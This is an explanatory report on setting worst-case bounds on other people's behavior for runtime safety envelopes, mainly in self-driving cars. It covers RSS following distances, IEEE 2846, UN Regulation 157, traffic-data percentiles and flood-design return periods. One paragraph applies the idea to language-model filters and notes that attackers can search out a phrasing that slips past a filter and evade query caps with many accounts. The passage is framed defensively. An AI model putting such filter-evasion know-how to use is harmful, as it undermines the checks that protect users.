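# Setting worst-case bounds on human and adversarial behavior for AI safety envelopes

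## What a safety envelope assumes about other people

A runtime safety envelope is a set of limits that a checker enforces on an AI system while the system operates. Engineers use envelopes where they cannot prove that the AI will always behave well, as in self-driving cars, aircraft, drones and, more recently, language models. Some limits concern only the machine, such as its top speed. Others depend on what the people around it might do. For example, the gap that a self-driving car keeps is safe only if the driver in front brakes no harder than assumed. This assumption is a behavioral bound, meaning the most extreme behavior by another person that the envelope can withstand. The envelope fails if someone exceeds the bound, but setting the bound too high makes the car drive very slowly. Choosing it well is hard because there is little data on extreme behavior and the people concerned never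 agreed to any limit.

### Planner and checker

The idea of a checker is older than today's AI and does not require an AI. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system, then less than two years in service on the jets, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

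In the general design, a primary controller, which may be a human, a neural network or anything else, proposes an action. A monitor lets the action through unaltered if it stays inside the envelope; otherwise, a backup controller replaces or modifies it. One widely used version is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. Only the backup and the switching logic need certification in advance. *S3A* (2012) sums up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics among its early uses.

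A checker only has to recognize a bad action and have a safer one ready. This is a much smaller job than driving well, so engineers can verify the checker more thoroughly. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification does not grow as the planner becomes more complex and does not have to be repeated when the planner changes. This is a large advantage when the planner is a neural network that its makers keep retraining. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories its generative model produces, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes an AI driving model paired with independent safety checks.

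The envelope should include only states from which the backup can still succeed. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is outside the envelope because no brakes can stop it in time. To keep the car inside the envelope, the checker needs a model of what happens next. That was comparatively easy for the F-16, since the ground doesn't move. On a road, much of what happens next depends on other people. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system departs significantly from the model, and in traffic the model includes the other drivers.

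### The following distance in RSS

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) shows where a safety envelope relies on an assumption about other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed the model at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)* describes it as a "safety envelope" around the car's decision-making that is independent of the planner and rejects proposed actions that could lead to danger.

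The RSS paper seeks a proof of safety because test mileage cannot provide enough assurance. It estimates that showing a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and a change to the planning software would restart the count. It also concedes that no proof can guarantee zero accidents, because a car boxed in on a busy highway cannot stop a neighbor from swerving into it. Its narrower aim is that the car should never cause an accident and should leave enough room for the reasonable mistakes of others.

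For one car following another in the same lane, this leads to a minimum gap:

$$d_{\min} = \max(0,\; D_r - D_f)$$

$$D_r = \rho v_r + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r}, \qquad D_f = \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, the delay before it starts to brake.
- $a$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that delay.
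- $b_r$ is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- $b_f$ is the hardest braking the front car will apply. This is the behavioral bound.
- The maximum in the first line means that a negative result counts as zero.

The distance $D_r$ is how far the rear car travels before it stops, on the pessimistic assumption that it is speeding up when the front car starts to brake. The distance $D_f$ is how far the front car travels while stopping. The proof assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear car, so once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both have stopped. The gap must therefore be smallest at either the beginning or the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at the end.

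The argument has a gap when the rear car has better brakes than the car ahead. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, noticed that the calculation can allow the rear car to pass through the car ahead mid-maneuver and still stop behind it. They added an equation for this case, which does not arise in the example that follows.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating by at most 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. In the worst case, it travels 6.95 m during the response time, another 0.25 m because of the acceleration, and 18.5 m while braking, for a total of 25.7 m. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 9.7 m, and the required gap is about 16.0 m. If it can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it stops in 12.1 m, and the required gap is about 13.6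 m. At 130 km/h, the two gaps differ by much more.

| Assumed hardest braking of the front car | Required gap at 50 km/h | Required gap at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 13.6 m | 51.6 m |
| 10 m/s² | 16.0 m | 67.8 m |
| No limit (the front car stops dead) | 25.7 m | 133.0 m |

Now suppose that the designers assumed the front car would brake at no more than 8 m/s², the rear car keeps exactly 13.6 m behind it at 50 km/h, and the front driver brakes at 10 m/s². The rear car follows every rule, but its gap is 2.4 m too short. In the worst case, it hits the stopped front car at about 19 km/h. The mathematics is still correct, but one of its premises was false. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that then "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident".

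They also acknowledge the opposite error. If the designer assumes no limit on the front car's braking, every car ahead counts as a stationary obstacle, and traffic cannot flow normally. This reduces what Koopman and colleagues call permissiveness, which is how freely a system can operate without breaking its own safety limits. The RSS paper leaves the choice of values to regulation, which doesn't settle what the choice should be based on.

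### Physical limits, norms and frequencies

A designer can defend a limit of 8 or 10 m/s² on how hard other drivers brake by citing what is physically possible, what people owe one another on the road, or how often anyone brakes harder. Each of these justifications fails in a different way.

Physics limits how hard a vehicle can brake, but the limit depends on the vehicle and its tires. On a flat road, the hardest possible braking is roughly the coefficient of friction (the ratio of grip to the weight pressing the tire down) times the acceleration of gravity (g, or 9.8 m/s²), so a coefficient of 1 would cap braking at about 1 g. Koopman and colleagues note that the coefficient can exceed 1 for some materials, so a rigorous proof would have to constrain which tires people install. They write that most vehicles are not built to brake above 1 g, but that this limit probably does not hold for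 every vehicle on public roads. Owners fit better brakes, stickier tires and aerodynamic parts, and braking also depends on the strength of the driver's leg.

A true physical limit justifies the strongest safety claim, since nobody can break it by being careless or malicious, but it can make the envelope unusable. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child on a fast electric bike could shoot out between them at any moment. This is physically possible, so a car prepared for it at every gap would have to creep along and block the street. Human drivers do not do this, which Mobileye attributes to society accepting some "reasonable risk" in exchange for being able to get around.

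The word "reasonable" brings in norms. RSS is officially an interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people should take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. On this view, the bound marks what a road user may expect of others who behave responsibly. A norm is practical because it can be stated before anyone has collected much data. The UK Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) uses a norm for the self-driving car's own conduct. It proposes the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver, describes how such a driver behaves, and declines to set a numerical target, partly because British trials will be too small for some time to show whether a vehicle had met one. The UN rules for self-driving cars use much the same phrase. The UN adopted them on June 24, 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits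 Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

A norm can settle who is at fault for an event without preventing it. German law forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a compelling reason, but people do it anyway. Deutscher Anwaltverein's *Plötzliche Vollbremsung ohne Grund führt zu hoher Haftung*, a notice from the German bar association, reports a case that a Hamburg court decided in September 2022. A driver overtook a truck, pulled back in and braked sharply for no good reason, and the vehicle behind ran into him. The court assigned him 70 percent of the liability. In AG Pfaffenhofen's *Endurteil v. 16.09.2022* (2022), a Bavarian local court considered a case involving a fox on the road. It held that braking hard is justified only to protect something worth at least as much as the people and property that the rule protects, and that a small animal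 is not worth that much. Many decent drivers would still brake for the fox, so an envelope that assumed otherwise would be consistent with the law and still lead to a collision.

Norms are also vague about quantities. The same German rule requires the driver behind to keep enough distance to stop even if the car ahead brakes suddenly, but it gives no deceleration figure for "suddenly". A designer who starts from a norm therefore still needs a number, which usually comes from looking at how people drive. The standard IEEE 2846 combines norms and observed behavior in its term "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) expresses such assumptions as simple inequalities, for instance that another road user's speed stays at or below a stated maximum.

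To base a bound on frequency, one records how people actually brake and picks a value they seldom exceed. Most braking is gentle, and the rare emergency stops lie in the tail of the distribution, far out at one end. Each instance of braking harder than the bound is called an exceedance. The expected number of exceedances grows with exposure, the amount of driving over which they can happen, so an event that one driver can reasonably ignore can be routine for a fleet. At an invented rate of one exceedance per million kilometers (engineers call this average interval the return period), someone who drives 15,000 km a year would meet one in about 67 years, longer than most people drive. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million driverless miles, or about 160 million kilometers, by December 2025, and at the same rate it would have met about 160.

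Frequency data can thus support an estimate of about how often an assumption will fail under a given bound, which neither physics nor a norm can provide. A regulator can accept or reject that figure. The estimate is only as good as the match between the data and actual road conditions. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites calibration studies in which RSS values fitted to average human driving could be too lax for bad conditions and too cautious for ordinary ones. Even a low failure rate does not guarantee that the next car will stay within the bound. Koopman and colleagues object that calling a value the worst case when it is only probably the worst "simply buries the problem". They would divide driving conditions into small, strictly bounded regions, prove safety within each, and use probability only for whether the car has correctly identified its region. The uncertainty would remain, but an assessor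 would know to look for it in that identification step.

A low failure rate also doesn't show that the car took reasonable care. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that matching the human accident rate is necessary but not sufficient, since careless and lawbreaking drivers account for much of that rate. This is a good reason to exclude drunk drivers when setting the standard for a machine's own conduct, but not when setting a bound on the behavior it may encounter from others.

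A language model behind a filter has the same structure. The model drafts an answer, as a planner drafts a maneuver, and a separate program checks the request and the draft and can block either. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend this division of labor for vehicles and robots that contain such models in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, together with explicit contracts that record the assumptions behind each component. For a text filter, the assumptions concern what users will ask and how much effort an attacker will spend. The closest thing to a physical limit on either is a cap on queries per account, which a person with many accounts can get around. Terms of use mostly restrain people who had no plans to attack. The frequency of dangerous requests in ordinary traffic is weak evidence about an attacker who searches for a rare phrasing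 that gets through and can then reuse it.

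## How designers and regulators choose the numbers now

The main industry standard, IEEE 2846, lists the kinds of behavior that need a bound but does not set the values. Regulators have set a few, and researchers have measured some from recorded traffic. The values differ widely. A German rule lets designers assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s², while one set of drone videos yields a maximum of about 2 m/s².

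### The procedure in IEEE 2846

IEEE, an international association of engineers, published the standard in April 2022. The committee behind it followed a fixed sequence of steps, which IEEE (2022) described in an overview shortly before final approval. It began with common driving situations, such as following another road user, driving alongside one, or approaching a corner that might hide one. For each situation, it listed the pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users and vehicles that could be present. For each of these, it reviewed the quantities that describe motion (speed, acceleration, braking, heading, response time and so on) and kept the ones that matter for safety in that situation. It then set a bound on each remaining quantity, written as an inequality.

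When a self-driving car follows another vehicle, only one inequality survives:

$$\beta^{lon}(t) \le \beta^{lon}_{max}$$

Here $\beta^{lon}(t)$ is the braking of the vehicle ahead at time $t$, and $\beta^{lon}_{max}$, which is $b_f$ in the RSS formula, is the hardest braking that the designer treats as reasonably foreseeable. The front vehicle's acceleration needs no bound, because speeding up takes it away from the car behind. If another vehicle is behind the self-driving car, the designer must also assume limits on how fast that vehicle may accelerate, how weakly it may brake and how slowly its driver may respond. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the sample list has speed, turning rate and response time.

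The standard gives no value for $\beta^{lon}_{max}$, and its definition of "reasonably foreseeable" doesn't determine one. The definition covers any behavior with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence but sets no minimum rate, so with enough data it would include braking that happens once in a billion kilometers. The overview presents IEEE 2846 as the only standard of its kind with "a framework for acceptable risk". The standard does provide a framework, but it doesn't specify the acceptable risk itself, which would be a tolerated rate of exceedance. The committee also collected methods for checking that a safety model uses the assumptions, but it set no pass or fail criteria for any scenario. The working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, puts perception and prediction errors outside the scope, so a car can satisfy every bound in the standard and still measure the distance to the car ahead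 incorrectly.

It would have been hard to choose the missing values from the literature. The committee reviewed 30 technical documents on how road users move, and the overview lists some of the pedestrian speeds it found. In laboratory studies, people walked at up to 1.8 m/s and jogged at up to 4.0 m/s. For jaywalkers at intersections, the maximum was 4.6 m/s in one source and 12.4 m/s in another group of sources. The last figure is almost 45 km/h, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. A designer could cite any of these as a maximum from the literature, and the highest is nearly seven times the lowest.

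Guidance on choosing values came later, in IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2025), known as IEEE 3321-2024. It covers how to find values for a given scenario, how to update them as the scenario unfolds, and how to validate them by comparing the safety model's output with "performance objectives of interest", which are left to the designer. Updating lets the values reflect what a pedestrian is doing, rather than using one number for all pedestrians. A designer might assume a low speed for someone waiting at the curb and a much higher one for someone already running. An amendment to the original standard, 2846a-2025, has almost word for word the same scope as the 2022 text. It covers the minimum set of assumptions but does not address how often real behavior may exceed them.

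### Figures written into regulations

At the start of 2022, the IEEE committee knew of only two such assumptions in any regulation. One, in a German regulation, allows a designer to assume that vehicles in front decelerate "with a maximum of 10 m/s²", slightly more than 1 g. In the 50 km/h example from the previous section, this behavioral bound gives a gap of 16.0 m.

The other came from UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 according to the United Nations treaty record. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The text from UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, classes any braking demand above 5.0 m/s² as an emergency maneuver. The IEEE overview treats this threshold as the limit of what is reasonably foreseeable. That seems a stretch,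 since the threshold applies to the self-driving car's own braking. A driver ahead could brake at 9 m/s², and a self-driving car following at a generous distance might never need to brake harder than 5 m/s².

Unlike the German regulators, the UN chose no figure for how hard the driver ahead might brake. Under Regulation 157, the system must avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes "up to its full braking performance", unless that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap. The regulation also fixes minimum gaps below 60 km/h, while national traffic rules set the distance above that speed. At 50 km/h a passenger car must stay 1.5 seconds behind, or 20.8 m. With the rear-car values from the earlier example, this gap would be enough even if the front car braked at nearly 20 m/s², or 2 g, which is far beyond what ordinary tires can do. At city speeds, it therefore hardly matters for such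 a car whether its designer assumed 8 or 10 m/s².

Cut-ins get a formula. The system must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that moves into its lane if

$$TTC > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the closing speed and $TTC$, the time to collision, is the gap divided by that speed. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs a distance of $v_{rel}^2/(2 \times 6)$ to shed the closing speed, and dividing by $v_{rel}$ turns this distance into the first term. The second term allows 0.35 seconds before the brakes act. The clock starts when the intruder's front tire is 0.3 m past the lane marking, and the duty applies only if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that and the intruder holds its speed.

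At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the threshold is 1.51 seconds, or about 21 m. If someone cuts in 25 m ahead, the system has to avoid the crash, but at 15 m it has to minimize the risk and is judged against what a "competent and careful human driver" could have done. The formula therefore works as a bound on how closely other people cut in, although it is derived from what the self-driving car can do in response.

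The same regulation also bounds speeding. If a system has to change lanes to reach a safe stopping place and its sensors detect no vehicle behind, it must assume that one is approaching just beyond sensor range, at 30 km/h over the limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. Drivers can legally exceed this bound on stretches of autobahn without a speed limit. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. This is 1.4 m/s, slower than every average walking speed in the IEEE list. The low figure does less harm than it would elsewhere, because these systems operate only on roads where pedestrians shouldn't be.

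None of these figures comes with an estimate of how often real behavior falls outside it. The cut-in formula is precise to a hundredth of a second, but it doesn't indicate whether one cut-in in a thousand or one in ten million is closer than it assumes. Under the global rules that the UN adopted in June 2026, manufacturers will instead need a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, a documented safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The choice of a bound then becomes part of the manufacturer's safety case, and an assessor can ask where the number came from.

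### Ranges drawn from recorded traffic

Regulators decide which crashes count against a system using the general principle that an automated vehicle should not cause injuries or deaths that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) treats the two conditions as independent, which gives four kinds of event. The safety evaluation covers only events that are both foreseeable and preventable, where a crash is evidence that the system is not safe enough. If an event is foreseeable but not preventable, the system should reduce the harm. Events that are preventable but not yet foreseeable are collected to improve future systems, and events that are neither are left to insurance and other social arrangements.

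The association bases the foreseeable range on real traffic data and defines one in detail for cut-ins on Japanese controlled-access highways. ISO 34502 (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2022) gives guidance for testing on controlled-access highways and has an annex on whether traffic data suffice for setting such ranges. Nakamura (2024) presents the standard together with the methods of the association and of SAKURA, a Japanese project that collects highway data.

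Engineers record many cut-ins and describe each with a few numbers, such as the gap, the closing speed and the sideways speed. They fit a probability distribution to these numbers and keep the region that contains all but a small fraction of cases. A range that ends at the 99th percentile leaves out one cut-in in a hundred. Treating the numbers together helps because a box built from separate maximums includes combinations that no vehicle can produce. The IEEE overview recommends excluding such combinations when generating tests.

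A percentile at least specifies how often the bound will be exceeded, which the UN and German figures do not. But it measures this per cut-in, whereas a passenger's exposure is per hour or per kilometer. If a car met one cut-in every 10 km (an invented figure), a cut-in would exceed the 99th percentile every 1,000 km on average. Companies also have an incentive to narrow the range under the Japanese scheme, because moving its edge inward turns some crashes from evidence of an unsafe system into accidents outside the evaluation. The companies that have to pass the test should therefore not be the only ones choosing the percentile.

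The "preventable" half of the principle also needs numbers, and the choice of model again changes the answer. Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi (2020), in *Safety assurance of automated driving systems*, simulated cut-ins for the European Commission's research center using three definitions of a preventable crash. The first was based on Japan's proposed model of an attentive driver, who reacts in 0.75 seconds and then brakes at up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). The second used the driver implied by the UN formula, with a 0.35-second delay and braking at 6 m/s². The third used a car that follows RSS, which they gave a reaction time of 1 second.

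With the self-driving car at 60 km/h and a closing speed of 50 km/h, the Japanese and UN models put the boundary between preventable and unpreventable cut-ins in nearly the same place, while RSS counted considerably more cut-ins as preventable. Although RSS reacts more slowly, it responds to sideways movement before the other vehicle has crossed the lane marking. Ciuffo and colleagues objected that nobody had properly validated the Japanese driver model and that it did not account for what better technology could do. They also worried that fixing RSS parameters in law might hinder innovation. As a compromise, they proposed excusing a crash only if both a validated driver model and the RSS model would also have crashed.

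### A bound from three hours of video

*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* is an attempt to supply the values that IEEE 2846 leaves blank. Novel Certad and two colleagues at Johannes Kepler University Linz wrote it in 2023 and knew of no earlier attempt to extract these assumptions from real data. They used existing drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. In almost three hours of weekday video, the drone captured 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A script treated each car in turn as the self-driving one, searched for four of the IEEE scenarios around it, and recorded how the other road users moved. The bound for each quantity was the largest value in the sample.

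In 328 cases of a vehicle ahead of another car, the hardest braking was 2.01 m/s². The maximum for cyclists was 2.46 m/s² in 132 cases, and for motorcyclists 1.94 m/s² in 17. Only three pedestrians walked along the road in front of a car, and Certad and colleagues warn that the figure for these pedestrians may not be representative, but they don't give this warning for the 328 vehicles. In 1,464 cases of pedestrians crossing without a crosswalk, the highest speed was 8.24 m/s, or about 30 km/h, six times the speed in the UN test. The fastest of 173 crossing cyclists reached 13.13 m/s, or 47 km/h. Sample maximums like these depend heavily on a single person or a single tracking error.

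The paper's results are meant for designers defining a safety envelope, so it is fair to put its braking figure into the RSS formula. At 50 km/h, a front car that never brakes harder than 2.01 m/s² needs at least 47.9 m to stop. The rear car from the earlier example stops within 25.7 m in the worst case. The rear car's distance minus the front car's is negative, so the required gap is zero.

A gap of zero is wrong even if the bound holds. The rear car now has the better brakes, the case that Koopman and colleagues found missing from the original formula. It closes in on the front car by about half a meter during its response time and by another half meter before it slows to the front car's speed. Their corrected equation gives a gap of about 1.0 m. If the driver ahead instead makes an ordinary emergency stop at 8 m/s², a gap of 1.0 m leads to a collision after about 0.45 seconds, before the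 rear car has started to brake.

The measurement may be good. People on a campus brake gently, and it would be surprising if 328 cases included a real emergency. But it would be a mistake for a designer to treat the hardest braking in a quiet sample as the hardest they should foresee. The IEEE definition doesn't rule out that mistake, because 2.01 m/s² is technically possible and occurred at a measurable rate.

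### Separate bounds for narrow conditions

Koopman and colleagues object that a merely probable worst case hides the problem, and their objection applies fully to a value like this one. The RSS proof is valid with 2.01 m/s² as a premise, but nothing in the proof shows that the value came from three hours of calm traffic. Koopman and colleagues also reject the more sophisticated option of putting whole probability distributions through the RSS equations, because the result would no longer be a proof.

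But a bound based on the true worst case across all conditions is useless too. They describe a steep valley with ice at the bottom, where the car in front slides down one side and partway up the other, then slides backward into the car that was following at what seemed a generous distance. To be safe against this everywhere, drivers might have to keep a kilometer apart even on a dry summer day.

They therefore propose proving safety separately within small regions, which they call micro-ODDs (an operational design domain, or ODD, is the full set of conditions in which a car may operate). One region might cover 54 to 56 mph on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway, and each region has its own worst-case gap. In their example, both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the rear car responds in 0.5 seconds and may accelerate at 0.3 g. The regions differ in how well each car can brake. If the rear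 car is on ice and the front car has good grip, the required gap is more than half a kilometer, or about 20 seconds of driving. The car keeps that distance only while it is in that region.

Software moves the car between regions as the evidence changes. If the temperature is near freezing after rain, it selects a region that assumes patches of ice, even if the sensors have detected none. If a ball rolls into the street, it selects one that assumes a child is about to follow. If conditions match no region, the car drives defensively and in most cases stops. Engineers can focus on the regions where cars do most of their driving and leave the rare ones crude and cautious. Each region also corresponds to a physical test that an assessor can run on a track.

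Confining the uncertainty to the choice of region helps with ice and slopes, which a car can measure or look up, but it helps less with people. By Koopman and colleagues' criteria, a separate region is useful only if the car can observe which region it is in, and it can't observe that the driver ahead has fitted racing tires or is about to brake hard. The ball in the street is a favorable case because the behavior comes with a visible warning. Within the dry-highway region, someone still has to choose a number for how hard a human driver will brake, which raises all the earlier difficulties again.

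### What caution costs

Designers accept bounds below the physical limit partly to keep cars usable in traffic. Modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², but Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software library that implements RSS, suggests 8 m/s² as a starting value for the hardest assumed braking. It says that too wide a spread between the weakest and hardest assumed braking makes a car too defensive to take part in dense traffic. German driving schools teach a rule of thumb of 4 m/s² for ordinary minimum braking and 8 m/s² for hard braking. *Parameter Discussion* describes its values as suggestions open to debate.

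The four available figures for the car ahead give these gaps in the 50 km/h example:

| Assumed hardest braking | Origin of the figure | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 m/s² | Largest of 328 cases in the Aachen video | 0 m (about 1 m when corrected) |
| 8 m/s² | German driving-school rule of thumb | 13.6 m |
| 10 m/s² | German regulation | 16.0 m |
| 12 m/s² | What modern cars can do | 17.6 m |

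Intel's own examples use more cautious assumptions about the rear car and produce much larger gaps. With a 2-second response time, the gap at 50 km/h is about 40 m if the rear car holds its speed while it responds. The gap doubles to about 80 m if the rear car may accelerate at 4 m/s² during those two seconds. Drivers in Germany customarily leave a gap in meters equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 25 m at this speed. On a busy street, other drivers would keep pulling into an 80 m gap, and the rear car would keep falling back to restore it.

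The drawback is even clearer for sideways movement. When two cars, each 2 m wide, are centered in adjacent 3 m lanes, each has half a meter between its side and the lane line. If a designer assumes that the other driver may drift toward the line for two full seconds before correcting, the assumed drift has to be tiny, or no car could pass another. Intel settles on a sideways acceleration of at most 0.2 m/s², followed by a correction at 0.8 m/s², which uses up exactly the half meter. It acknowledges that much higher sideways accelerations are physically possible. The value was chosen to fit the lane width and was not derived from how people steer.

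The Aachen data provide a rough check on Intel's sideways acceleration limit of 0.2 m/s². Among 2,832 cases of vehicles driving alongside another car, the highest sideways acceleration was 1.18 m/s², almost six times that limit. The strong accelerations must have been brief, because no vehicle in those cases exceeded a sideways speed of 0.31 m/s. Intel's calculation allows for 0.4 m/s, the speed a car reaches by accelerating sideways at 0.2 m/s² for two seconds. A bound on sideways speed would therefore have described these drivers better than the bound on acceleration did.

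Intel's following distances are restrictive mainly because of what they assume about the self-driving car, not because of the bound on the driver ahead. Intel's suggested starting values have the self-driving car take 1 second to respond, accelerate at up to 3.5 m/s² during that second, and then brake at 4 m/s² or more, while the car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s². At 50 km/h, these values give a gap of about 41 m. Raising the bound on the driver ahead from 8 to 12 m/s² adds only 4 m. Intel also considers forbidding the self-driving car to accelerate past the speed limit. For a car already travelling at the limit, this removes the assumed acceleration and reduces the gap to about 26 m, close to what German drivers customarily leave. The manufacturer can enforce that restriction in its own software, without assuming anything more favorable about other people. The bound on the driver ahead matters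 more at higher speeds, and at 130 km/h, raising it from 8 to 12 m/s² adds about 27 m.

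## How rare an exceedance must be

Of the figures in the previous section, only the Japanese percentile came with a rate at which real road users exceed it. Civil engineers usually start by deciding how often events may exceed the design basis, meaning the flood, wind or earthquake that a structure has to withstand, and then look for the load that matches that rate. A designer of safety envelopes can do the same with braking or speed, although estimating the matching value from limited data is a separate and harder problem. Engineers have several ways to choose the rate.

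### Return periods and probabilities

For structures, the exceedance probability is the chance that a load goes beyond a given value in one year. The return period is its inverse, so a flood with a 1 percent annual probability has a return period of 100 years. If the probability $p$ is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one exceedance in $n$ years is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

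A 100-year flood has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any given year, though many people think it arrives every 100 years. *What Are Flood Maps?*, from FEMA, the US agency that maps flood risk, gives a 26 percent chance of such a flood within 30 years, the length of many mortgages, which matches $1 - 0.99^{30}$. Over a century, the chance is 63 percent. On the Danube at Passau, the gaps between 100-year floods ranged from 37 to 192 years between 1501 and 2013, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *100-year flood*. The US Geological Survey (USGS) finds return periods easier to grasp when comparing floods, but prefers annual probabilities as a reminder that one rare flood does not make another less likely soon afterwards.

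On the road, exposure is measured in kilometers or hours. If exceedances happen independently with return period $T$, the chance of meeting at least one over an exposure $E$ is $1 - e^{-E/T}$. At the first section's hypothetical rate of one exceedance per million kilometers, someone who drives 15,000 km a year for 50 years has a 53 percent chance of meeting at least one.

Both formulas assume that exceedances do not cluster. Hard braking probably does cluster, because rain and holiday traffic affect many drivers at once. The long-run average stays the same, but a fleet concentrated in one city could meet several exceedances in one evening and then none for weeks.

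### What design codes require

Codes differ a great deal in the return periods they demand:

| Design basis | Return period | Chance of exceedance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Flood, US floodplain rules and insurance | 100 years | 39% |
| Wind, ordinary US buildings | 700 years | 7% |
| Wind, US hospitals and fire stations | 3,000 years | 1.7% |
| High water, Dutch upper rivers (before 2017) | 1,250 years | 4% |
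| High water, densely populated western Netherlands (before 2017) | 10,000 years | 0.5% |
| Waves, Norwegian offshore platforms, with normal safety margins | 100 years | 39% |
| Waves, Norwegian offshore platforms, without collapse | 10,000 years | 0.5% |
| Natural hazards, British nuclear plants | 10,000 years | 0.5% |

The American flood standard was a compromise and was not derived from a tolerated number of deaths. According to *100-Year flood* (Holmes and Dinicola, 2010), the 1 percent flood seemed "a fair balance between protecting the public and overly stringent regulation". The standard determines where insurance is compulsory and what people may build on a floodplain.

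The wind figures come from ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for loads on buildings. Older editions used a 50-year wind and multiplied the resulting load by 1.6. This gave uneven protection, because the worst winds exceed the 50-year wind by more on a hurricane coast than they do inland. Since 2010 the standard's maps have shown rarer winds directly, with longer return periods for buildings whose failure would do more harm.

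The Norwegian offshore rules require a platform to withstand the 100-year wave with the usual safety margins and to survive the 10,000-year wave, though possibly with damage. This is a sensible way to treat a rare but possible load. Similarly, a self-driving car could be required to avoid contact as long as the car ahead brakes no harder than a set level, and to prevent serious injury up to a higher level.

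The return periods in the table are times between exceedances, not between failures. A well-built structure usually has strength in reserve, so most loads slightly above the design basis do little harm. An RSS gap has no such reserve unless the designer adds one, so even a slight exceedance can make a car that keeps exactly the minimum gap hit the car ahead. But cars often follow at more than the minimum, and then an exceedance has no effect. The same return period can therefore mean very different amounts of safety, and copying 100 or 10,000 years from another industry would do little to establish how safe the cars are.

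### Van Dantzig's calculation for dikes

The Dutch had to choose a return period for their sea dikes after the flood of February 1, 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people and broke the dikes in 67 places. Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record at each place. The braking bound of 2.01 m/s² from the Aachen video came from the same rule. The mathematician David van Dantzig, advising the government's Delta Commission, replaced this rule with a calculation. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) starts from the observation that sea level has no practical upper limit, so every dike has some chance of being too low. Higher dikes cost more but flood less often, so the best height minimizes the cost of building plus the expected cost of future floods.

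In its simplest form, the calculation uses these quantities:

- $X$ is the number of meters by which to raise the dike.
- $I_0$ is the fixed cost of starting work, and $k$ is the cost of each additional meter.
- $p_0$ is the annual probability that the sea exceeds the present height.
- $\alpha$ says how quickly that probability falls with height. Records at Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937 fitted an exponential decline, so raising the dike by $X$ multiplies the probability by $e^{-\alpha X}$.
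- $V$ is the value of everything behind the dike, all of which a flood is assumed to destroy.
- $r$ is the interest rate. A fund that has to pay out an expected amount every year forever must hold that amount divided by $r$.

The total cost is therefore

$$C(X) = I_0 + kX + \frac{p_0 V e^{-\alpha X}}{r}$$

At the minimum, one more centimeter of dike costs exactly as much as the flood losses it prevents. Setting the derivative to zero gives

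$$X^* = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\alpha p_0 V}{r k}, \qquad p^* = p_0 e^{-\alpha X^*} = \frac{r k}{\alpha V}$$

The second expression is the exceedance probability at the best height. This is the tolerated rate, and it is an output of the calculation. It is lower where there is more to lose and higher where protection is expensive, and it does not depend on the dike's current height.

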